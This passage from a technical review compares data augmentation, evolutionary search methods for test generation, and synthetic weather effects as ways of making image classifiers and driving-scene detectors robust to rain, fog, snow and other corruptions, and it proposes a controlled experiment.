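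The differences in training time strengthen the case for variety. On ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, PGD training took about ten times as long per epoch as AugMix, and AugMax took about 1.5 times as long.

In the Sensei experiments, however, worst-of-10 beat random augmentation by almost ten points. One likely reason is that the studies used different tests. Gao and colleagues tested networks on the worst version of each photograph, made with the same kinds of change as the training images, while Wang, Xiao and colleagues averaged results over corruptions deliberately excluded from AugMix's operations. Hard images may better prepare a network for the worst cases of a known condition, and varied images for unfamiliar conditions. Sensei also kept its changes within narrow ranges, which probably stopped the images from becoming too hard to learn from.

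Other work suggests that such a limit exists. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, found that more diverse changes generally improved both accuracy and robustness, while harder changes improved robustness but somewhat reduced accuracy. *AROID* (2023) adds that accuracy and robustness can both fall if the images are harder than the network can fit, so the best level of difficulty depends on the network. Both papers study tiny adversarial changes, and the limit could differ for raindrops or darkness.

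More recent results also favour variety or easier examples, though they address slightly different questions. In *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), networks trained on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 resisted adversarial changes to easy images better than networks trained on a random 60%. The experiment compared easy and hard photographs, not easy and hard versions of the same photograph. *FuzzInsight* (2026) compares ways of choosing which images a coverage-guided tool should alter. Retraining worked better when the altered images came from a wide range of originals, and repeatedly altering a few could lead to overfitting.

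The best method may also depend on where the network will operate. *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for selecting retraining images and found that none was best for every kind of shift in the data.

None of these experiments compares hard versions of photographs with varied versions of the same photographs, using the same amount of computation for each. Sensei and worst-of-10 evaluate equal numbers of images, but both choose images by how hard they are. DistXplore's comparison uses equal numbers of retraining images but has no group made up of only the hardest sets.

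A small change to worst-of-10 would allow a fair comparison of hard and varied images. In every epoch, a program could draw ten random contexts for each photograph and run the network on all ten resulting images. One version would train on the image with the highest loss, another on the image whose network outputs differed most from those of images already used for that photograph, and a third on an image picked at random. All three would use the same number of network evaluations and training images. Testing them on both familiar and unfamiliar conditions would show whether the advantage of hard images depends on knowing the conditions in advance.

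## Evolving diverse images without a weather model

Sensei and DistXplore alter photographs with operations that a person chose in advance, such as rotation or brightening. A search can also evolve the picture itself, or the input to a network that generates pictures. This requires no formula for rain or fog, but makes it much harder to be sure what the finished picture shows.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

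A greyscale image the size of an MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^1,888 possible images, nearly all of which look like static.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015) that networks can still label such images with confidence. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) cite the example of a picture that looks like noise but that a network confidently labels a cheetah. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their pictures with MAP-Elites, the grid-based search that Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

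For a classifier, the grid can have one cell per class, and each cell keeps the image with the highest confidence so far for that class. Suppose the pizza cell holds an image that the network gives a 5% chance of being a pizza. If a mutated copy of the image in the cheetah cell scores 8% for pizza, it replaces the image in the pizza cell. The search can therefore improve the image for one class by mutating the image for another.

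These pictures expose a limitation of ordinary classifiers, which cannot output "none of these". They are less useful for finding coverage gaps. None of the existing labels is correct for them, so a developer would have to add a class for unrecognisable images to train on them. That might help the network reject static, but it probably wouldn't help it recognise a cat in the rain.

### DeepHyperion's grid of readable features

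*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applies MAP-Elites to handwritten digits. It converts each digit into a set of curves, moves their control points slightly, and turns the result back into pixels, which keeps the images closer to real handwriting. Its grid records visible features, so a developer can see which kinds of digit cause errors.

To choose the features, three of the researchers looked at digits and rated whatever properties seemed to distinguish them. They then looked for a formula that matched their ratings on 630 images:

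| Feature | Formula | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness, on which the raters also often disagreed with one another.

DeepHyperion scores a digit by subtracting the highest confidence for any wrong class from the confidence for the right one. If the network gives a "5" a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 30% chance of being a 6, the score is 0.3. A negative score means the network has mislabelled the digit. DeepHyperion picks a filled cell at random, mutates the digit in it, and finds the cell where the new digit belongs. It keeps the new digit if that cell is empty or if the new digit has a lower score than the one already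 there.

Each experiment started from 900 test images of the digit 5 and ran for an hour. Zohdinasab and colleagues repeated it 30 times for each pair of features and compared the results with DLFuzz, which adds noise to images to raise neuron coverage and cause errors, and with DeepJanus. The average number of mislabelled digits per run was:

| Tool | Mislabelled digits |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
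| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

DeepHyperion's errors also filled more than 100 cells for every pair of features, more than either rival's did. But 43 digits can fill at most 43 cells, so much of this lead follows from the number of errors and is weak evidence of their variety. Counting the cells filled by 43 randomly drawn errors from each tool would be a fairer test. The measure also favours the tool designed to increase it, as with Loki and its novelty scores. The experiments include neither a random baseline nor retraining.

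The finished grid also shows where errors are concentrated. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell if more than 80% of the digits generated for it were mislabelled and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell with eight digits, all mislabelled, would qualify. Thin digits that lean to the left fell into marked cells. Bold 5s were hard to label when part of the stroke closed into a circle, making them look like a 6 or a 9.

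DeepHyperion breeds from digits that are already close to being misclassified, so the thin, left-leaning digits it generates are likely to be harder to classify than those a person would write. These percentages therefore don't measure failure rates for ordinary handwriting.

The choice of features also limits what the search can find. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* acknowledges that MAP-Elites cannot add new kinds of cell during a run. The map has no axis for smoothness, so if a network's errors depended on it, they would not stand out. Enki does not need a list of features because it compares the network's responses, but a developer then has to look through the archive to see what the harmful contexts have in common.

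### DeepJanus and the boundary of failure

Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus to find pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. Together the pairs mark the boundary between success and failure. They gave the search a second goal, to keep the pairs different from one another, and applied it to digits, simulated driving and estimating gaze direction.

A pair is more informative than a single failure because the developer can compare, for example, a "5" that the network classifies correctly with a nearly identical one that it mislabels, and see which small change mattered. The distance between the boundary and ordinary inputs also indicates the network's quality, because a good digit classifier should fail only on digits far from normal handwriting.

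Applied to weather, DeepJanus would produce pairs of contexts, such as a raindrop with a radius of 6 pixels that leaves the network's answer unchanged and one of 7 pixels that makes it wrong. An Enki archive also contains contexts on both sides of this boundary, but they are spread over the whole range of behaviour. DeepJanus concentrates on the boundary, so it should locate the boundary more precisely but reveal less about what happens beyond it.

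### SINVAD and the latent space of an autoencoder

The curves that DeepHyperion and DeepJanus use suit digits, but nobody has an equally simple description of a cat. SINVAD, by Kang and colleagues, therefore learns a description with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. The decoder should also turn randomly drawn vectors into plausible images, as with MUNIT's style codes. For MNIST, the vectors have 400 numbers.

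The main search works as follows:

1. SINVAD encodes a test image i₀ and adds random noise to its latent vector to create a population.
2. It decodes each vector into an image i and runs the network on it.
3. If the network's label is the same as for i₀, the score is infinite. Otherwise it is the distance between the two latent vectors, |E(i) − E(i₀)|.
4. SINVAD breeds the vectors with the lowest scores, using crossover and small mutations.

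The search therefore looks for the smallest change to the latent vector that alters the label. The decoder keeps the image looking like a digit. When Kang and colleagues ran a similar search on raw pixels, the images looked like static.

To check whether the images lie near the network's decision boundary, SINVAD switched off random neurons several times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. The variation was 0.75 for 10,000 of its digits and 0.14 for ordinary test images.

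SINVAD can also search for an image of one class that the network labels as another. The share of attempts that succeed indicates how easily the network confuses the two classes. Kang and colleagues tested this by swapping some labels between 0s and 1s during training. It took fewer swaps to raise the success rate than to raise the error rate on the ordinary test set, so the success rate was a more sensitive sign of the bad labels.

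However, an image halfway between two classes may have no correct label. One of SINVAD's images could be either a 4 or a 9. Low confidence is a reasonable output for such an image, and adding it to the training data as a "4" could harm training. Kang and colleagues judged realism only by looking at examples.

### Searching the inputs of generative adversarial networks

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) replaces the autoencoder with a conditional GAN, which creates an image of a requested class from a list of random numbers. The algorithm evolves this list, which has 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10, and compares the classifier's label for the image with the requested class.

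They tried two scores. Let p₁ and p₂ be the classifier's two highest probabilities and pₖ its probability for the requested class k. Then

f₁ = 1 − p₁

f₂ = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − pₖ)

The search maximises these, which rewards uncertainty as well as error:

| Classifier's output | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% requested class | 0 | 0 |
| 100% one wrong class | 0 | 1 |
| 50% requested class, 50% one wrong class | 0.5 | 1.5 |
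| 10% for each of ten classes | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% each for two wrong classes | 0.5 | 2 |

The first score ranks a confident error no higher than a confident correct answer. The second distinguishes them, but it still ranks hesitation above a confident error, even though the error is usually more dangerous.

Over 400 generations, the search produced about 1.5 million digits and 4 million CIFAR-10 images with each score. With f₁, the classifier mislabelled 24% of all the digits and 58% of all the CIFAR-10 images. With f₂, it mislabelled 35% and 75%. Except for f₂ on digits, the average score stopped improving after about 50 generations, so many of the mislabelled images may be close copies of one another. Nesmachnow and Toutouh list diversity among their aims but do not measure it.

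The article compares the evolutionary search with repeated local search, which mutates a single list and restarts when it gets stuck. With the same number of evaluations, evolution found 28% more errors on digits and 36% more on CIFAR-10. (The article gives 22% and 27% because it divides the difference by the larger total.) Breeding helps, but the comparison does not show how many errors the generator would produce from random inputs.

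### A diffusion model with a random baseline

*EvoSeed* (Kotyan, Mao and Vargas, 2024) did include random search. EvoSeed uses a diffusion model to generate images of a given CIFAR-10 class. It evolves the seed, the random noise the model starts from, to lower the classifier's confidence in that class. In the main comparison, it can change each number in the seed by at most 0.1. It tries up to 28 seeds in each of 100 generations and stops when the classifier first makes an error.

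The baseline, RandSeed, makes random changes within the same limit. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each classifier mislabelled, for one of the two diffusion models tested:

| Classifier | Original seeds | RandSeed | EvoSeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4 | 57.1 | 65.7 |
| Trained to resist common corruptions | 4.1 | 51.5 | 64.9 |
| Trained to resist small overall changes | 4.1 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
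| Trained to resist small changes to every pixel | 6.1 | 49.6 | 83.3 |

Random changes alone produced 86% of EvoSeed's increase in errors for the ordinary classifier and 56% for the classifier in the last row. The two classifiers trained against tiny pixel changes failed least often under random changes but most often under EvoSeed, so their training gave no protection against evolved seeds.

The random images are much less like the originals, though. Their structural similarity to the originals was about 0.25, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for EvoSeed, where 1 means identical. Both methods are supposed to stay equally close to the original seed, so the baseline may not have run under quite the same conditions. If many of the baseline's images no longer show the requested class, its success rate is too high and EvoSeed's real advantage is larger.

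EvoSeed does not reward variety, so any variety in its results comes from starting with different seeds and classes. In contrast, the Michigan State group's method for finding adversarial examples groups failures by the kind of wrong answer, such as a particular incorrect label, and looks for a diverse set of small image changes within each group. These groups resemble Enlil's separate archives, and the method also treats the network as a black box. The same grouping would suit weather, where a developer might want to know all the ways rain can make a network mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian.

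### Whether people agree with the labels

All these searches count an error when the network's answer differs from the image's intended label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people whether the images really had those labels.

They generated images with five tools, starting from the digit 5 for MNIST and the house numbers, and from pizza for ImageNet. Every image had fooled the network under test. Two people labelled each one, with the option of answering that it showed no digit or object of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can give it any label from the dataset, and then check separately whether that is the original label. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that people recognised as belonging to the dataset, and the second is the percentage of those that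 kept their original label:

| Tool | How it makes images | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Adds slight noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| DeepXplore | Changes the light or adds patches | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DeepJanus | Moves the curves of a digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |
| SINVAD | Changes a latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
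| Feature Perturbations | Changes a generator's early layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |

An image is useful for finding errors only if it passes both checks. About 8% of SINVAD's house-number images do (90% × 9%). Most of the others looked like good house numbers but showed a different digit, so the network may well have classified them correctly.

Feature Perturbations also uses a GAN for digits, and only about half of its MNIST images passed both checks. This casts doubt on Nesmachnow and Toutouh's claim that people could correctly classify all their images, and they describe no human study to support it. If about half of their errors were genuine, their 35% success rate on digits would fall to about 19%.

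The study is limited by its small ImageNet sample of 20 images per tool. The two people agreed on the validity of only ten of SINVAD's 20 images. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed, including about a quarter or more of the house numbers from each tool. These images were probably among the most ambiguous, so the true shares could be lower. The study also used only one starting class per dataset, and a 5 may change into another digit more easily than a 1 does.

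Selecting only the images that fool the network makes the problem worse. A perfect classifier would appear to fail only on images whose label had changed, so every reported failure would be a false alarm. In their earlier work on DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella found more invalid images among the failures of a good network than among those of a poor one. Weather searches could run into the black-image problem in this way after retraining. Once a network copes with moderate darkness, its remaining failures are more likely to come from pictures that are too dark for anyone to make out.

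### Why automatic checks are not enough

Asking people about every image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks, SelfOracle and DAIV. SelfOracle flags images that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. DAIV works similarly but also needs examples of images that do not belong. Overall, the checks matched people's judgements of whether an image was recognisable in 78% of cases.

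Both passed all of SINVAD's house numbers, although few had kept their original label. An image can resemble the training data even if a 5 has become a 1. Both also passed every ImageNet picture, including SINVAD's jumbles of realistic textures that people could not identify. But they rejected at least 99% of DeepJanus's house numbers, which are black and white, while people recognised 61% of them.

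The last result matters for weather because a network with a coverage gap for fog has no fog in its training images. If the check uses an autoencoder trained on the same images, it might reject clear, correctly labelled pictures of fog as unfamiliar and discard the images that the developer needs.

### What a weather model adds

At worst, a raindrop or a brightness change stops a person from seeing the object, but a generator may turn the object into something else. DeepJanus had a similar problem with house numbers, where its curves described the photographs poorly.

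People can also check weather with less effort. Riccio and Tonella needed two judgements for each of 1,080 images, and those judgements apply only to those images. To check an Enki archive, people could look at each of its 50 contexts on 20 photographs, 1,000 images in all. This would give a rough estimate of how readable each context is on thousands of similar photographs.

A raindrop's settings are also easier to act on than a latent vector, which is as hard to interpret as TACTIC's style vectors. But a generator might produce images that a raindrop formula can't, such as an unusual breed of dog or a lorry seen from below.

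A developer could combine DeepHyperion's readable grid with simulated weather. KITTI's labels include a box around each object, so a program can calculate how much of the box a raindrop covers. One axis of the grid could show this share, and the other could show how blurred the drop is. The developer would learn little from errors in cells where the drop covers most of the box, but errors in cells where it covers less than a tenth would suggest a weakness in the network.

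## Synthetic weather against real weather and plain augmentation

A formula that adds raindrops to an image leaves the cars and the road where they were, so the original labels usually still apply. But a network that performs well on simulated drops could still fail on real ones. Enlil's two photographs of real raindrops are too few to test this, and DESIGNATE's gain on Cityscapes was on streets in fair weather. Other researchers have trained networks on synthetic weather and tested them on photographs of real rain, fog and snow.

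### How close simulated rain comes to real rain

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains about 4,000 labelled road photographs, divided equally among fog, rain, snow and night. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic weather with these photographs and with BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The researchers worked at neurocat, a company that developed its own weather effects. They took 1,820 clear or overcast daytime photographs from BDD100K and made 35 versions of each, using seven effects at five strengths. Some of the effects use an estimate of each object's distance, so that fog thickens with distance.

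To compare two sets of images, they passed both through a network trained on ordinary photographs and measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between the resulting features. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance is

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If a feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in one set, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other, the distance is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. The full version compares all the features at once, including how they vary together.

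Unaltered clear photographs from BDD100K were at a distance of 73.6 from its real rain photographs, and overcast ones were at 64.9. The 35 synthetic sets averaged 74.3, so adding the effects did not, on average, bring the images closer to real rain. Only two sets were closer than the overcast photographs, the best at 62.0. The sets with artificial sun glare, at about 66, were closer to real rain than the sets with rain streaks, at 77 to 87. This may be partly because BDD100K's rain is often mild. Assion and colleagues found that many of its rain photographs were hard to tell from fair weather, with small puddles as the only sign of rain.

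ACDC's rain is easier to see, but the synthetic images were further from it, with an average distance of 129.3 and the closest set at 117.9. ACDC's clear-weather photographs were only 83.8 from its rain. The change of camera and location therefore seems to have mattered more than the weather, which makes it hard to judge synthetic rain from one dataset against real rain from another.

Assion and colleagues also trained a classifier on 4,310 photographs from the internet to tell fog, rain, snow and sunshine apart. On real ACDC photographs, it was right 78.5% of the time and recognised 87% of the rain images. The most complete synthetic rain effect combines an overcast sky, streaks, wet streets, drops on the lens and fog. At its three highest strengths, the classifier labelled more than 91% of the images as fog. Even at the lowest strength, it labelled 46% as fog and only about 10% as rain.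 These labels are partly reasonable because the effect includes fog, but a developer who used it to test a network in heavy rain would mostly have been testing it in something like fog. The classifier recognised synthetic fog more reliably, labelling 99% of the best set as fog.

The lightest version of this effect was slightly closer to real rain than to real fog on a second distance measure, yet the classifier still preferred fog. Assion and colleagues therefore proposed a score that compares the distance d to the intended weather t with the distances to each of the other n − 1 kinds of weather u:

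C(X, t) = Σ d(X, u) / d(X, t) − (n − 1)

If a set X is at distance 4 from rain and at distances 5, 6 and 4 from the other three kinds of weather, it scores 5/4 + 6/4 + 4/4 − 3 = 0.75. With the second distance measure, this score correlated at 0.90 with the number of images that the classifier labelled as rain. A developer could use the score to check a transformation function before starting a search, but would need some real photographs of every kind of weather.

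### Training on synthetic rain for real rain

The same researchers then tested whether their images improved a network's performance in real rain. They started with DeepLabv3, a segmentation network trained on BDD100K, and measured its mean IoU, the average of the IoU over 19 classes. It scored 61.43% on BDD100K and 50.67% on ACDC's rain photographs. They trained a separate copy for 30 more epochs on each synthetic set and tested all the copies on the same rain photographs. The table averages the five strengths of each effect:

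| Training images | FID to ACDC rain | Mean IoU on ACDC rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 124.2 | 51.76% |
| Wet street, with lens drops at the two highest strengths | 122.9 | 51.14% |
| Shadow and sun glare | 124.0 | 50.98% |
| Overcast sky | 121.2 | 50.86% |
| No further training | 124.1 | 50.67% |
| Puddles | 121.1 | 50.65% |
| Dense fog | 146.2 | 50.17% |
| All rain effects combined | 145.5 | 49.86% |

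The best set, with fairly light rain streaks, reached 52.09%, a gain of 1.4 points. By comparison, the score drops by almost 11 points from BDD100K to ACDC's rain. The average gain over all 35 sets was 0.1 points, and 11 sets made the network worse. Even these figures are optimistic, because Assion and colleagues chose the best of each copy's 30 epochs using the same rain photographs on which they reported the score. They also didn't train a copy for 30 more epochs on the unaltered photographs. The sun-glare sets raised the score in rain by about 0.3 points, so some of the benefit may come from more training alone.

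Images closer to real rain tended to give better results. The correlation between FID and mean IoU was −0.77, so Assion and colleagues treat FID as a way to choose training images without labelling anything. But much of the correlation comes from the thick fog and the combined rain effect, which were both far from real rain and bad for training. The other five effects have FIDs between 121 and 124, and the most distant of them, rain streaks, gave the best results. FID seems more useful for rejecting bad simulations than for choosing among reasonable ones.

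Another neurocat experiment compared synthetic rain with a much simpler change. Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024), in *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, trained an object detector on 2,000 clear photographs from the Zenseact Open Dataset, then tested it on 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 taken in real rain. Their measure, mean average precision, summarises precision at different levels of recall and averages it over the classes:

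| Training | Clear | Real rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| With random mirror images | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| With mirror images and synthetic rain | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| With three rainy versions of each photograph in the same batch | 26.3% | 23.9% |

Mirroring the photographs produced two thirds of the largest gain. The best method raised scores by 1.8 points in both clear weather and rain, so the gap between them did not shrink. Synthetic rain may have worked as general augmentation instead of teaching the detector about rain.

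Hammam and colleagues report a much larger gain for a segmentation network. Its score rose from 37.4% to 53.6% on ACDC's rain photographs, but fell from 72.8% to 64.8% on clear Cityscapes photographs. The training images included 300 from ACDC and 2,075 from Cityscapes, and it is unclear whether the original network had also trained on those 300 or how many of them showed rain. If only the retrained network was trained on them, much of the improvement could come from real photographs taken with ACDC's cameras.

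### Generated fog, rain and snow

Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll, in *Time to Shine* (2024), used the image generator Midjourney to create whole road scenes from written descriptions. They generated about 18,000 images of fog, rain and snow, selected 1,538, and drew boxes around the cars by hand. They then retrained four detectors that had already learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each training set had 512 clear photographs plus either 512 more clear ones or 512 generated images of one kind of weather. The table shows average precision for cars, averaged over the four detectors:

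| Second half of the training set | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 33.7% | 37.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Clear photographs, some with simulated fog | 33.5% | 39.0% | 33.6% | 40.2% |
| Generated fog | 32.7% | 40.0% | 33.0% | 40.4% |
| Generated rain | 32.7% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 41.1% |
| Generated snow | 32.6% | 38.7% | 32.6% | 41.5% |

Generated fog and snow images helped in real fog and snow, but generated rain images did not help in real rain. Rothmeier and colleagues suggest that many of the rainy test photographs looked like clear weather, as Assion and colleagues found with BDD100K. Each kind of generated image also lowered the clear-weather score by about a point.

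The fog column should be read with some caution because it appears to include Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear photographs with simulated fog, but the gain does not depend on those images alone. On a harder collection of real photographs, many from Flickr, generated images raised the average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, by 13.9% in fog and 8.2% in snow relative to training on clear photographs.

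A simple fog overlay produced 57% of the gain from generated fog without any new scenes or hand-drawn boxes. Overlays of snowflakes and rain streaks did almost nothing. The overlay of simulated raindrops, the closest test of Enki's own condition in real weather, changed the rain scores of three detectors by half a point or less. The score of the fourth, FCOS, fell from 35.6% to 23.7%. It fell almost as far in clear weather but was unaffected when rain streaks accompanied the drops, so the training run probably went wrong. The drops were added at random to about a quarter of the images in the second half of the set, whereas Enki would have selected drops that change the network's behaviour. The test photographs may also have been taken with few drops on the lens.

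The detectors also did worse in fog after this retraining than before it. FCOS and another detector, RetinaNet, originally scored 44.8% and 45.0%, but 42.1% and 41.0% after retraining with generated fog. Replacing their output layers and training on only 1,024 images evidently lowered their scores more than the fog images raised them. Rothmeier and colleagues consider the comparison with the original detectors unfair because COCO is so much larger, but a developer choosing a detector for foggy roads would still prefer the original.

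### Traffic signs and learned variation

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used MUNIT, the translator that TACTIC's weather styles resemble, to help train traffic-sign classifiers. In one experiment, which used real photographs from a German benchmark, Robey trained the classifiers on dark photographs of the ten most common kinds of sign and tested them on bright ones. A second experiment did the same with low and high contrast. MUNIT learned to turn one kind of photograph into the other, and Robey added its outputs to the training images.

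Robey also tested the method on snow, rain and haze in CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images from Belgian street videos and from a simulator. These are not tests in real weather. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, describe how they added the effects to videos with Adobe After Effects, at five levels of difficulty. Robey's classifiers trained on clear signs and the mildest level. The table gives their accuracy on real photographs and on the most severe simulated weather:

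| Training | Bright (real) | High contrast (real) | Snow (simulated) | Rain (simulated) | Haze (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% | 67.0% | 52.8% | 80.4% | 51.2% |
| One random version | 78.5% | 73.6% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 58.8% |
| Hardest of ten | 79.1% | 73.9% | 68.4% | 81.6% | 60.4% |
| Five random versions | 82.0% | 78.4% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 62.5% |
| Gradient search for hard versions | 74.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 47.0% |

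The first two columns are good evidence that learned changes can help with real differences in light. The improvement of up to 17 points on bright signs is far larger than any in the rain experiments. But the translator was trained on bright photographs of signs from the same collection. If those photographs had labels, a developer could train on them directly, and Robey left the comparison with direct training to future work. Brightness is also easier to imitate than rain, since it adds no streaks, reflections or drops.

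Random versions did as well as the hardest of ten, which seems to contradict the Sensei experiments, where worst-of-10 clearly beat random augmentation. The way Robey's program selects images may explain the difference. It draws a random version of every photograph in a batch of 64, repeats this ten times, and keeps the *batch* with the highest total loss. Hard and easy versions largely cancel out within a batch. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, choosing the hardest of ten versions separately for each photograph raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations. Choosing the hardest of ten whole batches raises it by only an eighth as much, because the average of 64 losses varies an eighth as much as a single loss. So the result is weak evidence against selecting hard images. The gradient search, which is stronger, did worse than random versions in four of the five columns.

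Adjusting each image to a standard brightness and contrast may be a simpler remedy for darkness. In the experiments by Temel and colleagues, even simple classifiers lost only a few points on darkened images because they made this adjustment first. On CURE-TSR's darkened signs, Robey's ordinary classifier scored 47.6%, and training with the German brightness translator raised this to 73.0%. The two sets of experiments used different test images, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a developer should still try the adjustment before searching for harmful brightness settings.

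### Fixed corruptions and random augmentation

Researchers can also test robustness without a search. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four related to weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five fixed levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every photograph.

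Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For corruption c,

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. If the network's error rates in fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 55%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the network's corruption error for fog is 170 / 350, or about 49%. The mean corruption error is the average of this value over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

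ImageNet-C tests every network on the same images, so scores are easy to compare. An Enki archive depends on the network used to generate it, so it can't be used to compare networks in this way. But ImageNet-C's five severities of fog cannot reveal a failure that occurs only at one unusual combination of settings. Its snow and fog are also simulated, so a good score doesn't prove that a network works in real snow.

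AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also introduced in 2019, is a cheap way to improve such scores. It makes three altered copies of a photograph x by applying short random chains of simple operations, such as rotation or reducing the number of colours. It then blends them with the original:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

AugMix draws m and the weights w₁ to w₃ at random, with the weights adding up to 1. It makes two such blends and adds a loss term that grows as the network's outputs for the original and the two blends diverge. The method requires no rain simulation or search.

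Rothmeier and colleagues found that their generated images worked better than AugMix on the harder collection of real photographs, clearly in fog and snow but only slightly in rain. This suggests that a more specific method can improve on general augmentation in real fog. But the generated images added new scenes as well as new weather, while Enki's contexts add only weather.

All these experiments use network designs from 2019 or earlier. Developers now often start with much larger networks pretrained on huge collections of web photographs, which probably include plenty of rain and snow. Such networks may have a smaller coverage gap, which would leave less for augmentation or search to add. Consistent with this, the original FCOS and RetinaNet, which were trained on COCO's larger collection, scored better in fog than the retrained versions.

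### Whether training carries over to other disturbances

Some results fit the view that augmentation helps only with disturbances that resemble the training images, which would mean that a developer needs to simulate each kind of weather accurately. The simple fog overlay in the experiments by Rothmeier and colleagues raised scores by 1.3 points in fog but by no more than 0.3 points in rain or snow. Temel and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated signs with every effect except haze, and accuracy in haze still improved for six of the seven methods they tested. They attribute this to similarity, because some of the training effects used the same operations as their haze effect, which combines smoothing with changes in exposure, brightness and contrast.

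Other results do not fit this pattern. Generated rain raised the average score in snow by 1.1 points, 72% of the gain from generated snow, but did not improve performance in rain. In the AugMax experiments, AugMix also improved accuracy on corruptions that its operations deliberately exclude. Even training on exactly the effects used in the test does not guarantee higher accuracy. When Temel and colleagues added their own effects to 20 training photographs of each sign, average accuracy on the same effects fell by 0.45%. Driving simulator images with those effects, but also new angles and lighting, raised average accuracy for all seven methods, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

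A likely explanation is that similar effects help most when they appear in many different scenes. Enki applies its contexts across the whole training set, which should be better than reusing 20 photographs of each sign, but it does not create new scenes.

General augmentation can also reduce accuracy if it changes an image's meaning. Mirroring helped the detector in Hammam and colleagues' experiments, but flipping traffic signs lowered average accuracy by 6.78%, because a mirrored "no left turn" sign looks like a "no right turn" sign.

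### An experiment to settle Enki's case

On simulated images, random contexts produced most of Enki's gain, and nobody has tested whether the remainder carries over to real weather. An experiment could find out by retraining the same network in five ways:

| Group | Training images | A gain over the previous row would show the benefit of |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The original photographs | – |
| Standard augmentation | AugMix, with any harmful operations left out | General variety |
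| Random weather | A new random context for each disturbed image | Simulating the weather |
| Selected weather | The 50 most novel of 500 random contexts | Selecting for novelty |
| Enki | 50 contexts from an evolutionary search of 500 | Breeding new contexts |

All three weather groups should use the same transformation function and parameter ranges, and should alter the same share of the photographs. The ranges should produce only images that people can still label. Another network trained on labelled photographs of real bad weather would show how much improvement is possible.

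The compute budget has to include the search. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as running the network on it, so Enki's search, at 1,000 photographs per context, takes about as much as training on 167,000 images. Langford's original KITTI detector trained on about 159,000 images, counting each image once per epoch, so the search would take about as much computation as retraining the detector once. The first three groups should therefore be allowed about twice as many epochs as Enki's. The group with selected weather already uses as much computation as the search to evaluate its 500 random contexts.

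The real test photographs should come from the same cameras and places as the training images, since the distances measured by Assion and colleagues suggest that a change of dataset can matter more than a change of weather. For raindrops, researchers could photograph a static scene through a clean sheet of glass, spray the glass with water, and photograph the scene again. The labels for the first photograph would also apply to the second, except for objects that the drops hide completely. The test should also include clear photographs, to measure any accuracy lost in good weather after retraining. Researchers should use a separate set of photographs to choose the best epoch.

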